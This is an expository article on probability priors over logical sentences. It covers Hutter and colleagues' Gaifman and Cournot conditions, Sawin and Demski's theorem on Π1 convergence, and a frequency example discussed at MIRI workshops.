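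Hutter and colleagues started from a practical question. If a reasoning system holds a set of sentences, each with some probability of being true, what probability should it give to other sentences? They wanted the probabilities to be consistent with what the system already knows, allow a consistent inference procedure, and reduce to ordinary deduction when the given probabilities are all 0 or 1. The probabilities should also support Bayesian learning from evidence, converge to the truth in the limit, and allow general hypotheses to be confirmed. The last goal was the hard one. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues wrote in a shorter companion paper, *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, that the inability to confirm such hypotheses "has plagued most if not all systems so far".

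### Higher-order logic and separating interpretations

In first-order logic, "for all x" ranges only over individual objects. Higher-order logic also has variables for properties, for functions, and for functions that take other functions as inputs. For example, PA needs a separate induction axiom for every formula, so it has infinitely many axioms. Higher-order logic can state induction on the whole numbers in one sentence: for every property p, if p holds of 0, and p holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then p holds of everything.

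This sentence does not rule out extra objects beyond the ordinary numbers, because Hutter and his co-authors use the semantics that the logician Leon Henkin introduced in 1950. In this semantics, each interpretation comes with its own collection of properties, which may leave some out, and "every property" covers only those in the collection. Being an ordinary number is a property that holds of 0 and passes from x to x + 1, so if the collection includes it, induction implies that every object is an ordinary number. If the collection leaves it out, the interpretation can contain extra objects. The advantage of this semantics is that the logic has a complete proof system and is compact, meaning that if every finite part of a set of sentences has a model, so does the whole set. Most of the paper's results hold in any compact logic, including first-order logic, and the small examples below are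 first-order.

Since the richer language does not remove the extra objects, the paper also restricts interpretations. An interpretation fixes which objects exist and what each symbol stands for. It is separating if, whenever two expressions stand for different functions, the language has a name for some argument at which the functions differ. A property is a function from objects to truth values, and "for all x, A(x)" means that A is the same function as the property that holds of everything. So in a separating interpretation, every false general law has a counterexample with a name in the language.

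The following interpretation is not separating. It contains the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus a second chain of objects …, c − 1, c, c + 1, … that runs forever in both directions. The successor function takes each object to the next one in its chain. The only names are 0, "the successor of 0", "the successor of the successor of 0" and so on, so no object in the second chain has a name. Suppose the property B holds of everything except c. Then B(0), B(1), B(2) and every other nameable instance are true, but "for all x, B(x)" is false. Logicians call an object like c a non-standard number.

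### The Gaifman and Cournot conditions

Under the Gaifman condition, the probability of a general law equals the limit, as n grows, of the probability that its first n instances are all true. The paper uses a general form of the condition, in which the instances cover every named object. In arithmetic, the numerals 0, 1, 2 and so on are enough, because other names, such as 3 + 5 and 2 × 4, refer to the same numbers.

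A law implies each of its instances, so any finite conjunction of instances is at least as probable as the law. If a gap between the two probabilities remains in the limit as more instances are added, it is the probability that all the nameable instances hold but the law fails. The Gaifman condition requires that gap to be zero for every law. Hutter and colleagues prove that a coherent prior meets the condition exactly when it puts all its probability on separating interpretations.

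Suppose, for example, that a prior gives probability 1/2 to the interpretation with the non-standard number c, 1/4 to an interpretation in which B holds of everything, and 1/4 to one in which B fails only at 5. Someone who checks B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on rules out the last interpretation on reaching 5. From then on, confidence in the law stays at 1/3, because the instances have a joint probability of 3/4 and the law has a probability of 1/4.

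The other condition takes its name from Antoine Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician who held that an event of probability zero, if someone singles it out in advance, will not happen. Read in reverse, this means that anything that could happen needs a probability above zero. There are two versions for sentences:

- A prior is strongly Cournot if every sentence that has a model has a probability above zero.
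- A prior is Cournot if every sentence that has a separating model has a probability above zero.

With no starting axioms, the random-theory prior is strongly Cournot, since every consistent sentence has at least its own weight. This is what prevents it from meeting the Gaifman condition. Recall the sentence K, which implies A(0), A(1), A(2) and every further instance but also states that something is not A. The interpretation with the second chain gives K a model, if N holds of the ordinary numbers and A of everything except c. A strongly Cournot prior must therefore give K a positive probability. Now compare K with the law "for all x, A(x)". Both imply every finite conjunction of instances, and they exclude each other, so

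P(A(0) and … and A(n)) ≥ P(for all x, A(x)) + P(K)

for every n. The limit of the left-hand side exceeds the probability of the law by at least P(K), and the Gaifman condition fails.

The plain Cournot condition avoids this conflict. If the numerals are the only names, K has no separating model. The object that is not A would need a name, but A holds of every named object. A Cournot prior may therefore give K probability zero.

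### Building a prior that meets both conditions

The paper's Theorem 40 states that some prior is both Gaifman and Cournot, provided the language has only countably many symbols. The proof constructs one:

1. List all the sentences that have a separating model, as C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on.
2. For each Cᵢ, pick one separating interpretation in which it is true.
3. Give the i-th interpretation a mass of 1/(i(i + 1)). If the same interpretation comes up more than once, add its masses together.
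4. Let P(A) be the total mass of the chosen interpretations in which A is true.

The masses are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. They add up to 1 because 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), so everything after the first 1 in the sum cancels. The prior is coherent because it is a weighted average of complete consistent theories, one for each interpretation. It is Cournot because Cᵢ is true in the i-th interpretation and so has a probability of at least 1/(i(i + 1)).

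The prior is Gaifman because every interpretation in which a law fails has a counterexample with a name. Among the first m interpretations, at most m such counterexamples are needed to cover every failure of a given law. Once the conjunction of instances includes them, it is false in each of those interpretations where the law fails. Only the interpretations after the m-th, whose total mass is 1/(m + 1), can still make the conjunction true and the law false. The gap between the probabilities of the conjunction and the law can therefore be made as small as one likes by increasing m.

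The construction leaves the choice of interpretations largely open. Suppose the list begins with "B(0)", "not B(0)", "not B(1)" and "for all x, B(x)". For "B(0)", with mass 1/2, one can pick the interpretation in which B holds of every number. Any suitable interpretations will do for "not B(0)" and "not B(1)". For the law, with mass 1/20, B must again hold of every number. The law then has a probability of at least 0.55. The unlisted interpretations have a total mass of 0.2, so after someone observes B(0) and B(1), the law's probability is at least 0.55/0.75, or about 0.73. But if the interpretation picked for "B(0)" is one in which B holds only of 0, the law's guaranteed probability after the same two observations is only 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. The theorem guarantees that the law's probability converges to 1 in both versions if B always holds, but before that the two probabilities can differ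 widely.

Hutter and his co-authors also use a prior of this kind to answer the question that motivated the paper. Among all the probability assignments that agree with what the system has been told, they choose the one with the smallest relative entropy to the prior, which measures how much information the change adds. Suppose the system is told only that A has probability 0.9. The new probability of any sentence D is then 0.9 times the prior probability of D given A, plus 0.1 times its prior probability given "not A". If the system is told that A is certain, the method reduces to ordinary conditioning on A, and everything that follows from A gets probability 1.

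### Why both conditions are necessary

A prior learns, or confirms, a general law if the law's probability tends to 1 as the evidence grows to include every nameable instance of the law. Theorem 27 states that a prior confirms every general law that has a separating model exactly when the prior is both Gaifman and Cournot.

Let L be the law "for all x, A(x)" and let Eₙ be the conjunction of its first n instances. Since L implies Eₙ, the probability of L given Eₙ is P(L)/P(Eₙ). As n grows, P(Eₙ) never rises and never drops below P(L), so it converges to a limit that is at least P(L). If P(L) is zero, no evidence can raise it. A prior therefore confirms L, meaning that the probability of L given Eₙ tends to 1, exactly when P(L) is positive and P(Eₙ) converges to P(L).

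One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If L has a separating model, then P(L) is positive by the Cournot condition and P(Eₙ) converges to P(L) by the Gaifman condition, so the prior confirms L.

Conversely, suppose a prior confirms every law that has a separating model. Any sentence C is equivalent to a general law, namely "for all x, C and x = x". If C has a separating model, the prior confirms this law, so P(C) must be positive. The prior is therefore Cournot.

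It remains to show that the prior is Gaifman. For laws with a separating model, confirmation already requires P(Eₙ) to converge to P(L). Now suppose L has no separating model, and fix any separating interpretation. L is false in it, so A fails at some object with a name t. Let C be the sentence "not A(t)", and let L′ be the law "for all x, A(x) or C". C is true in this interpretation, so L′ is too. The prior therefore confirms L′, and the probabilities of the finite conjunctions of its instances converge to P(L′).

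L′ is equivalent to "L or C". L and C exclude each other, so P(L′) = P(L) + P(C). The conjunction of the first n instances of L′ is equivalent to "Eₙ or C". Once t is among the first n names, Eₙ and C exclude each other too, so the conjunction has probability P(Eₙ) + P(C). This sum converges to P(L) + P(C), so P(Eₙ) converges to P(L), as the Gaifman condition requires.

### Black ravens

The paper applies the theorem to a standard example from the philosophy of science, the question of how confident someone should be that all ravens are black after seeing n black ravens and no others. The ravens are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and B(i) means that raven i is black.

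Under a prior that is both Gaifman and Cournot, the probability of a general law tends to 1 as more and more instances confirm it. Suppose "all ravens are black" has prior probability 0.01, and let dₙ be the prior probability that the first n ravens are black but some later one is not. After n black ravens, the law has probability 0.01/(0.01 + dₙ). This is 1/2 when dₙ is 0.01, and 99 per cent when dₙ is about 0.0001. The Gaifman condition ensures that dₙ tends to zero. The probability that the next raven is black also tends to 1, because the law implies that it is black.

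The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes. The hypothesis "Every raven is black except number 1,000,000" also has a separating model, so it has a positive probability, and observing that the first 999,999 ravens are black doesn't rule it out.

A naive prior might instead treat each raven's colour as a separate fair coin flip. The first n ravens are then all black with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The probability that raven n + 1 is black, given that the first n were, is 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ divided by 2⁻ⁿ, which is 1/2 however large n is.

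This prior also gives the law "all ravens are black" probability zero, even after n black ravens. For any m larger than n, the law can be no more probable than "the first m ravens are black", which has probability 2 to the power of −(m − n) given n black ravens. This shrinks to zero as m grows. Someone with this prior would be certain that a non-black raven exists, and no number of black ones could change that. The prior satisfies the equality in the Gaifman condition for this law, since both sides are zero, but it fails the Cournot condition. The random-theory prior, by contrast, fails the Gaifman condition.

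Hutter and his co-authors conclude that a prior must take quantified sentences into account from the beginning, even if one only wants to predict individual ravens. This conclusion is too strong for prediction alone. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the next raven is black with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n black ones, which tends to 1 as n grows. But the first n ravens are all black with probability 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero, so the law that all ravens are black still has probability zero. The law can be confirmed only if its initial probability is positive.

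The result also depends on which objects the language can name. Many versions of higher-order logic include a description operator, which turns a property into a name for the one object that has it. In the interpretation with the second chain, "the object that is not B" would name c. The list of instances would have to include this object, and someone who had checked only B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on could no longer approach certainty that B always holds. The authors therefore leave the operator out and note that sentences that use it can be paraphrased. They did not know how to keep it and avoid the problem.

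### What the Gaifman condition does to arithmetic

For ravens the Gaifman condition gives the right behaviour. In arithmetic it gives a prior that already knows every answer.

Let Q be the conjunction of the axioms of Robinson arithmetic. The natural numbers are a separating model of Q, so a Cournot prior gives Q positive probability and can be conditioned on it. The conditioned prior is still Gaifman, since "Q and for all x, A(x)" is equivalent to the law "for all x, Q and A(x)". Every closed expression in this language is provably equal to a numeral, so any object named by a closed expression is also named by a numeral.

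We can go through the sentences of arithmetic in order of how many layers of quantifiers they have. A finite calculation can settle those at the lowest level. Q proves the true ones and refutes the false ones, so the true ones have probability 1 and the false ones have probability 0.

Suppose that every sentence up to some layer has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and take a law "for all x, A(x)" whose instances all belong to that layer. As with Goldbach's conjecture, if the law is false, it implies a false instance, so it has probability 0. If the law is true, every finite conjunction of its instances has probability 1, and by the Gaifman condition so does the law. A sentence that begins with "there is" is equivalent to the negation of a law, so its probability is correct too. Repeating the argument layer by layer extends the result to every sentence of arithmetic.

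The twin prime conjecture takes two such steps. For a given m, if there is a pair of twin primes above m, a calculation finds it, and "there is a pair above m" has probability 1. If there is none, calculation confirms only that each candidate fails. The Gaifman condition extends these individual failures to all candidates, so "there is a pair above m" has probability 0. It then extends the results for individual values of m to the conjecture itself. Anyone who uses this prior and accepts Q must therefore give the twin prime conjecture probability 1 or 0, even without a proof. The sentence that expresses the consistency of PA gets probability 1 in the same way.

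Since the conditioned prior coincides with truth, Tarski's theorem implies that no formula of arithmetic can define it and no program can approximate it. No program can approximate the original prior either. If one could, it could also approximate the probability of A given Q by dividing its estimates for "A and Q" by its estimates for Q. Even a program with a halting oracle could not approximate either prior, because any probabilities it can approach are still definable in arithmetic.

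According to Mercier and colleagues, Gaifman and Marc Snir had essentially stated this result in 1982, without a proof. Gaifman and Snir's remedy was to call a prior definable if a formula defines its values on simple empirical sentences such as "B(3) and not B(7)", since these values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that such sentences contain no arithmetic beyond the numerals, so the remedy defeats the purpose of having arithmetic in the language. They also prove that a coherent prior automatically meets the Gaifman condition if it assigns probability only to interpretations whose objects are exactly the named ones, so one cannot avoid the result by dropping the condition while keeping the intended subject matter.

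### The paper's remarks on approximation

The paper leaves open how to compute the prior. Theorem 40 requires finding a particular separating interpretation for each sentence and then checking which other sentences are true in it. A second construction avoids choosing interpretations by going through all sentences in order and splitting the probability at each step between the sentence and its negation, which forms a tree. A branch gets probability zero if no separating model makes all its sentences true. Whenever a branch denies a general law, the next step names a counterexample and gives it all of that branch's probability. For example, the step after "not all ravens are black" might give all the branch's probability to "raven 4 is not black."

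This makes the result Gaifman, but it breaks the Cournot condition, since "not all ravens are black, but raven 4 is" now has probability zero. The paper fixes this by building a separate tree for each sentence that has a separating model, with that sentence taken as true at the root, and averaging over the trees.

To find the probabilities of a few sentences to within 1 per cent, one needs only finitely many of these trees, each to a finite depth. With the masses from Theorem 40, the first hundred trees are enough, because the rest have a total mass of 1/101. If a new sentence comes up later, one should extend the existing trees rather than start again, because starting again could lead to different choices each time, and the guesses might then converge to the wrong values.

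Every step depends on whether some combination of sentences has a separating model, which no program can decide. Hutter and colleagues suggest that even an incomplete method for answering such questions might be useful. For arithmetic, however, answering them is as hard as deciding which sentences are true. By the same induction on quantifiers, every separating model of Q agrees with the ordinary numbers on every sentence of arithmetic, so "Q and A" has a separating model exactly when A is true.

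The paper also outlines a reasoning agent that starts with background knowledge, watches a stream of objects, and works out how confident to be that every raven it will ever see is black. Hutter and colleagues call this agent fictitious because many of its operations are incomputable, and they describe finding reasonable approximations as the main challenge for future work.

### An ideal of induction or a model of mathematical doubt

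Hutter and Demski discussed the prior in July 2013, after Laurent (2013) recommended the work to Demski in *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, a mailing-list thread named after the companion paper. Demski replied that he and others had considered something similar at a recent MIRI workshop and had decided that the Gaifman condition was probably a bad idea. He sketched the induction on quantifiers and concluded that the condition seemed useless for a prior meant to represent mathematical uncertainty, because it leaves none once someone accepts the basic facts of arithmetic.

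Hutter accepted the mathematics but replied that he meant the prior as a model of induction, not of doubt about truths that have no proof. He saw it, like Solomonoff's prior, as "a theoretical gold standard to approximate and aim at". He conceded that it is computationally much worse than Solomonoff's, which a program can at least approximate in the limit, but he considered it inductively more powerful. He also thought that any practical approximation would have to preserve the Gaifman condition for hypotheses of practical interest, and he knew of no other method that handled general laws correctly.

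Hutter also suggested that someone unsure whether 1 + 1 = 2 should treat the Peano axioms as general hypotheses rather than as a starting point, with individual arithmetical facts as the data. The probability of the axioms would then converge to 1.

This does produce probabilities between 0 and 1, but they represent uncertainty about what symbols mean. Before someone accepts any axioms, "+" and "×" could stand for any functions, and the prior spreads its probability over the possibilities. Once Q fixes their meanings as addition and multiplication, every sentence of arithmetic has probability 0 or 1. Demski wanted to represent the uncertainty of a mathematician who is sure of the axioms but unsure about the twin prime conjecture, which this prior does not do.

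The prior therefore shows what ideal learning of general laws would look like, but it cannot guide a program that has to work with unproved mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues later called the prior "quite desirable" but dropped the Gaifman condition from their own algorithm, because no approximable method can satisfy that condition and also be coherent in the limit. Demski had hoped to keep a weaker version of the condition that covers only Π1 sentences, but MIRI workshop participant Will Sawin had already found that even much weaker versions lead to bad results.

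## Sawin and Demski's theorem on true sentences that get low probability

Participants at a MIRI research workshop in July 2013 spent about a day on Demski's 2012 paper and then discussed how to improve on it. The random-theory prior never gives an unprovable general law probability 1. The Gaifman condition would fix that, but a prior that meets it gives every sentence of arithmetic probability 0 or 1, and no program can approximate such a prior. Demski suggested the compromise of requiring probability 1 only for true Π1 sentences.

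For a prior that is coherent with respect to PA, the compromise is to require that every true Π1 sentence have probability 1 in the limit of the approximation, or Π1 convergence for short. PA proves each single case of a true Π1 sentence by calculation, so each case already has probability 1. If the probability of the general sentence is to approach 1 as the cases accumulate, it must therefore be 1 from the start.

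Nothing is obviously wrong with this. A program can approximate the truth values of Π1 sentences taken on their own. It guesses "true" for each one and changes the guess to "false" if it finds a counterexample, so no guess changes more than once.

### Why the compromise was attractive

For any list of axioms that a program can print, the claim that the axioms are consistent is a Π1 sentence, as it is for PA. A consistent system of this kind that includes PA cannot prove its own consistency, but a prior with Π1 convergence would give probability 1 to the consistency of every such system. An agent using it could start from PA, come to accept that PA is consistent, add this as an axiom, accept the consistency of the stronger system, and so on. Demski saw this as a possible step towards AI systems that can trust their own reasoning, which was one of MIRI's goals.

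One objection is that such an agent is not a list of axioms. Its probabilities are the limits of a sequence of estimates, and claims about limits are more complicated than Π1 sentences. Demski answered that Π1 convergence covers many of these claims too. A Σ2 sentence has the form "there is an m such that for all n, R(m, n)". If it is true, then "for all n, R(m, n)" is a true Π1 sentence for some particular m. Π1 convergence gives that Π1 sentence probability 1, so the Σ2 sentence, which it implies, must also have probability 1.

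For example, the probability of a sentence S is above 0.7 if and only if, for some number c above 0.7, every estimate for S from some stage onward is at least c. This condition is a Σ2 sentence, so the prior would give probability 1 to every true claim of this form about its own values, and to every true matching claim about upper bounds. Demski noticed that this is very close to probabilistic reflection, a form of accuracy about one's own probabilities that an earlier MIRI workshop had studied.

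### The theorem and a diagonal proof

During the workshop Will Sawin, then at Princeton, proved that the compromise has a serious drawback. An approximable prior with Π1 convergence and some plausible coherence properties must give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences. He and Demski described the result in a technical report, *Computable probability distributions which converge…*, which MIRI released in December 2014.

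A self-referential sentence is enough to prove it. Let Pₙ(S) be the program's estimate for the sentence S at stage n, and let P(S) be the limit of these estimates. Gödel's method yields a sentence A for which PA proves the following equivalence:

A holds exactly if, for every m, there is an n > m with Pₙ(A) < 1/100.

A is true if the program's estimates for A drop below 1 per cent infinitely many times. A is equivalent to a Π2 sentence, because anyone can check a single estimate by running the program.

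Suppose A is false. Then there is a stage, say stage 5,000, after which every estimate for A is at least 1/100. The sentence "every estimate for A after stage 5,000 is at least 1/100" is then a true Π1 sentence, so it has probability 1. It contradicts A, so P(A) = 0. The estimates for A therefore converge to 0, which means they eventually fall below 1/100 and stay there. But that makes A true, contradicting the assumption that A is false. So A is true.

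Since A is true, infinitely many of its estimates are below 1/100. The estimates converge, so their limit is at most 1/100.

The same argument works for any positive threshold in place of 1/100, and one sentence can cover them all. Let B be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "for every k and every m, there is an n > m with Pₙ(B) < 1/k". If B were false, then for some k and m, Pₙ(B) would be at least 1/k for every n > m. That would again be a true Π1 sentence that contradicts B, so P(B) would be 0, and the estimates could not stay at or above 1/k. So B is true, and P(B) is 0 because it is at most 1/k for every k.

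If P(B) and P(not B) add up to 1, the prior gives probability 1 to a false sentence, and updating on evidence cannot correct this. B is not very long either, because apart from a few symbols it only has to describe the approximating program. Demski thought the error looked rather severe. Probabilities for unproved mathematics are meant to be partly right where complete knowledge is out of reach, but this prior is completely wrong about B.

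The theorem also conflicts with the floor requirement that Hahn described five months later. B is true, so PA does not refute it, and B should therefore have a positive probability. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues present the theorem in this form, as four requirements that cannot all hold at once: approximability, Π1 convergence, a very weak kind of coherence, and "non-dogmatism", the rule against extreme probabilities for sentences that nobody can prove or refute.

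### Full coherence rules the compromise out

Garrabrant and colleagues also mention, without proof, that approximability, Π1 convergence and full coherence are incompatible even without non-dogmatism. The theorem implies that a prior with all three properties would give probability 0 to a true Π2 sentence, but no such prior exists. The theorem's only real examples are therefore priors that are less than fully coherent.

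The only coherence rule that the diagonal proof above uses is that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive sentences add up to at most 1. The stronger result also requires that a sentence be at least as probable as any sentence that implies it.

Turn the estimates for each sentence into a verdict of "yes" or "no". The verdict starts at "no", switches to "yes" when the estimate rises above 0.6, and switches back only when the estimate falls below 0.4. Because the estimates converge, they cannot cross the gap between 0.4 and 0.6 infinitely often, and every verdict eventually settles. Now let L be a sentence for which PA proves

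L holds exactly if, from some stage on, the verdict on L is always "no".

If the verdict on L settles at "no" after stage m, then "the verdict on L is 'no' at every stage after m" is a true Π1 sentence. It has probability 1 and implies L, so P(L) = 1. The estimates for L then rise above 0.6, so the verdict must settle at "yes". If the verdict settles at "yes", the corresponding Π1 sentence has probability 1 and excludes L, so P(L) = 0 and the verdict must settle at "no". Both cases are impossible, so no such prior exists.

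Without the rule about implication, examples are easy to find, though unattractive. One function gives probability 1 to every true sentence in Π1 form and 0 to every other sentence. A program can approximate it by searching for counterexamples, and two sentences with probability 1 never exclude each other, because both are true. The function gives probability 0 to every sentence in Π2 form, true or false.

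### Settling for less than certainty

The argument about verdicts still applies if the prior only has to give every true Π1 sentence a probability of at least 0.99, instead of 1. P(L) would then have to be at least 0.99 in the first case and at most 0.01 in the second, and both values are well outside the gap.

No coherent, approximable prior can give every true Π1 sentence at least some fixed positive probability. Suppose one did, and let c be the largest such bound. Then some true Π1 sentence T has a probability below 1.5c. For any other true Π1 sentence S, "S and T" is equivalent to a true Π1 sentence, so its probability is at least c. The probability of S given T is therefore greater than c/(1.5c), or 2/3. So conditioning on T gives a prior in which every true Π1 sentence has a probability above 2/3. This prior is still coherent, and a program can approximate it by dividing the estimates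 for "S and T" by those for T. The argument about verdicts rules out any such prior.

Every approximable coherent prior therefore gives some true Π1 sentences probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. This includes the random-theory prior, whose shortfall from probability 1 earlier looked like a tiny amount set by the weight of one long sentence. The shortfall may well be tiny for a particular sentence such as Goldbach's conjecture, but no bound below 1 holds for all true Π1 sentences.

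Anyone who wants a prior to be both coherent and approximable must accept that it will give some true sentences low probability. This is also true of the logical inductors of 2016, but Garrabrant and colleagues show that they still come to assign high probability to the claim that consistent axioms will produce no contradiction within any specified period.

### What it would take to keep Π1 convergence

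The alternative is to give up approximability. Demski's random process can start from any consistent set of axioms. If it starts from PA together with every true Π1 sentence, the resulting prior is coherent and gives all true Π1 sentences probability 1. It also gives every true sentence at least that sentence's weight, because a true sentence never contradicts the starting axioms. B can't be constructed here, because it would have to refer to a program that approximates the prior, and no such program exists.

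No ordinary program can approximate this prior, but a program with a halting oracle could. The oracle would determine which Π1 sentences have counterexamples, and the program would then search for contradictions as before. This compromise is less demanding than the full Gaifman condition, which even a halting oracle is not enough to satisfy in arithmetic.

### Probabilities that need not add up to one

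Demski thought it might be more fruitful to weaken coherence. The usual defence of coherence is the Dutch book argument, which shows that someone with incoherent probabilities will accept a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The argument assumes that every bet eventually pays out, but a bet on an undecided mathematical sentence may never do so. If "no payout" is a possible outcome, P(S) and P(not S) can add up to less than 1. Demski pointed to intuitionistic probability, which allows this.

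At the workshop, Marcello Herreshoff proposed an extreme version in which the random process draws only Π1 sentences. If the process starts from PA, it discards every false Π1 sentence, because PA refutes it, and keeps every true one. With probability 1 it therefore ends up with PA plus all true Π1 sentences. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the final theory proves it. True Π1 sentences get probability 1, as intended, but the theory leaves some more complicated sentences undecided, and these sentences and their negations all get probability 0.

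The proof never assumes that P(S) and P(not S) add up to 1, so it also covers priors with gaps. An approximable prior with gaps and Π1 convergence still gives B probability 0. Gaps make this conclusion less damaging, because "not B" can have probability 0 too, which leaves B undecided instead of certainly false.

A further problem with Herreshoff's variant is that no program can approximate all of its probabilities. The variant does obey the rule about implication, because a theory that proves a sentence also proves everything that follows from it, so the argument about verdicts applies. The difficulty begins with Σ2 sentences. To estimate the probability of one, a program would look for an m that has not yet failed. If the sentence is false, every m eventually fails, but there may always be another candidate to try, so the estimate can jump between 1 and 0 for ever.

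Demski thought the variant might be too limiting, but he liked the general direction. He also noted that it would keep some of the self-knowledge, since the true Π1 sentences would still imply the true Σ2 sentences.

More recently, Mercier and colleagues go further and suggest considering probabilities over "impossible worlds", which are sets of sentences that may contradict one another. They would require only that someone who has learned A and "A implies B" can conclude B. A prior could then avoid the argument about L in two ways. It could permanently withhold certainty from some implications that PA proves, or it could keep some weight on worlds that contain both L and its negation. They offer this as a direction for research and do not construct such a prior.

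### How bad the errors are

Demski did not regard the theorem as fatal. Some of the errors it predicts concern sentences like B, which refer to the prior's own estimates. These errors correspond to failures that probabilistic reflection cannot avoid either, and he found them quite tolerable. An agent could be wrong about such sentences and still be reasonable about the twin prime conjecture. But he added that there could be many more errors, and the theorem sets no limit on them. Tolerating errors also helps only if the prior is not fully coherent, since no version of the compromise exists for a coherent one.

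### Whether Gaifman and Snir had the result in 1982

In an online discussion of the theorem, someone asked whether it was a special case of Theorem 3.7 in Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 paper on probabilities over rich languages. Alex Mennen had looked at the paper and thought Sawin and Demski's theorem was probably not a special case.

The definitions support him. Gaifman and Snir interpret the symbols of arithmetic in the standard way in every model they consider, so each of their probability functions assigns probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic, including every true Π2 sentence. By Tarski's theorem, no program can approximate such a function. Sawin and Demski's theorem is about approximable priors that give some true Π2 sentences a low probability, so no prior falls under both results.

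## Frequencies and the 90 per cent example of December 2013

Much of what mathematicians believe about unproved sentences concerns frequencies, such as the share of primes among numbers of a given size. At the December 2013 workshop, the computer scientist Paul Christiano pointed out that the random-theory prior handles such information badly. Under the workshop's frequency requirement, a reasoner who learns only that exactly 90 per cent of 10^100 unrelated sentences are true should give each of them a probability of about 0.9. The random-theory prior instead gives about 0.5 to the ones with short descriptions.

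Hahn wrote up the example. According to MIRI's *7 New Technical Reports and a New Paper* (2013), several of the workshop's results build on research that Christiano and others did between workshops.

### Inferring a frequency and applying one

A reasoner can use individual cases to estimate a frequency, or use a known frequency to judge an individual case. Someone who checks 1,000 randomly chosen sentences out of 10^100 and finds 900 true can conclude that the overall share is probably within about two percentage points of 90 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats this as enumerative induction and holds that, on any good account, large enough random samples should very probably strongly support the true proportion, even if they cover only a tiny fraction of the population.

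Christiano's example goes in the opposite direction, from a known frequency to the probability of one particular sentence. The probability of 1/10 that Yuan gives to each value of a distant digit of π is a simple case. When Yuan wrote, nobody had proved that the ten digits occur equally often in the long run, but they occur almost equally often in the digits that people have computed, and it seems natural to apply that frequency to a digit nobody has seen.

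In the online discussion of the workshop's results, one participant called the two directions "generalization" and "specialization". The participant thought that most existing proposals, including Demski's, could already learn a rule such as "P is true of 90 per cent of the numbers up to 10 million", and that the workshop had concentrated on how to apply such a rule. Applying a rule without exceptions is trivial, since "P is true of every odd number" implies P(994,543). A frequency doesn't settle whether P is true of a particular number, and frequencies can conflict. If P is true of 90 per cent of all numbers up to 10 million but of only 60 per cent of those ending in 3, the reasoner needs some way to choose between 0.9 and 0.6 as the probability of P(994,543).

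### How short sentences use up the exceptions

Let φ be a new property that the axioms do not constrain, so that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are logically independent. Hahn assumes that a sentence and its negation always have the same weight. The process is then as likely to draw φ(n) as "not φ(n)", so each φ(n) starts with probability 1/2.

Suppose the theory already contains the sentence X, "exactly 90 per cent of the φ(n) with n below 10^100 are true". X allows 10^99 exceptions. While the process is settling the first few cases, X rules nothing out, so each case is still a fair coin flip. After about 2 × 10^99 flips, half have come out false, which uses up the exceptions, so the remaining 8 × 10^99 cases must all be true.

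This would do no harm if the process reached the cases in a completely random order. Each φ(n) would then have a 20 per cent chance of being one of the coin flips and an 80 per cent chance of coming later, so its probability would be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. But the process tends to draw short sentences first, so φ(7) is almost certain to be one of the coin flips. Its probability therefore stays near 0.5, and the long sentences must average more than 0.9 to compensate.

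The sizes are easy to work out if the language writes n digit by digit and each extra digit divides the weight by 11, as in the grammar Demski uses for numbered symbols. Suppose X is an axiom and the pool contains only the φ(n) and their negations. When the exceptions run out, the process has settled about 13 per cent of the cases with 100-digit numbers, 79 per cent of those with 99 digits, and nearly all the shorter ones.

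| Length of n | Share of all cases | Probability of φ(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 digits | 90% | 0.93 |
| 99 digits | 9% | 0.61 |
| 98 digits or fewer | 1% | 0.50 |

The average over all cases is 0.9, as X requires, but none of the three groups has that probability.

A long number can also have a short description. Hahn's example is the number c formed by the last 100 digits of the integer part of π × 7^(7^(7^7)). No computer could work out those digits, but the description fits on one line. If the starting theory includes enough arithmetic, φ applied to this description is equivalent to φ applied to the digits written out. The process therefore settles φ(c) early, through the short description, and φ(c) also gets a probability of about 0.5.

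Few numbers have a short description, as c does. There are fewer than 2²⁰⁰ (about 10^60) descriptions shorter than 200 bits, so at most about one in 10^40 of the numbers below 10^100 has one. The prior is badly wrong about only a tiny share of cases, but these include every case that anyone could ask about in a short sentence.

Hahn describes the prior as "extremely confident" that short sentences are counterexamples to the trend. This is an exaggeration for a single sentence, which has a probability of only 0.5 of being a counterexample, but it is fair for short sentences taken together. Given the known frequency, we would expect about 100 exceptions among a thousand short sentences, yet the prior assigns a probability close to 1 to there being more than 400.

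### Conditioning on a sentence that is itself in the pool

One reader objected online that the calculation does not condition on X. If the pool contains only the φ(n) and their negations, the process makes every combination of truth values equally likely. Conditioning on X removes the combinations in which X is false and leaves the rest equally likely. Each φ(n) is true in 90 per cent of the remaining combinations, so its probability is exactly 0.9.

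The reader illustrated this with three unrelated sentences a, b and c, and let X be "exactly one of them is true". Coin flips make the eight combinations of truth values equally likely. Three of them fit X, so a, b and c each have probability 1/3 given X. The note's procedure would instead assume X and then flip a fair coin for a, giving it probability 1/2. According to the reader, the note had used the probability of a where it needed the probability of a given X.

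Hahn said he had written the note in a rush and could believe that something in it was fishy. He replied by adding X and "not X" to the pool. Suppose a, X and their negations are short, and b, c and their negations are much longer. The process then almost always settles a and X first. Neither restricts the other, so the four possible results are equally likely. Conditioning properly on X means discarding every run in which X is false. In half of the remaining runs, a is true, which makes b and c false. In the other half, exactly one of b and c is true, with equal chances. As b and c get longer, the probabilities therefore approach 1/2 for a and 1/4 each for b and c, although X treats the three sentences alike.

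How far they depart from 1/3 depends on when the process settles X.

| Lengths | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and X short, b and c much longer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| a short, X as long as b and c | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| X much longer than a, b and c | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

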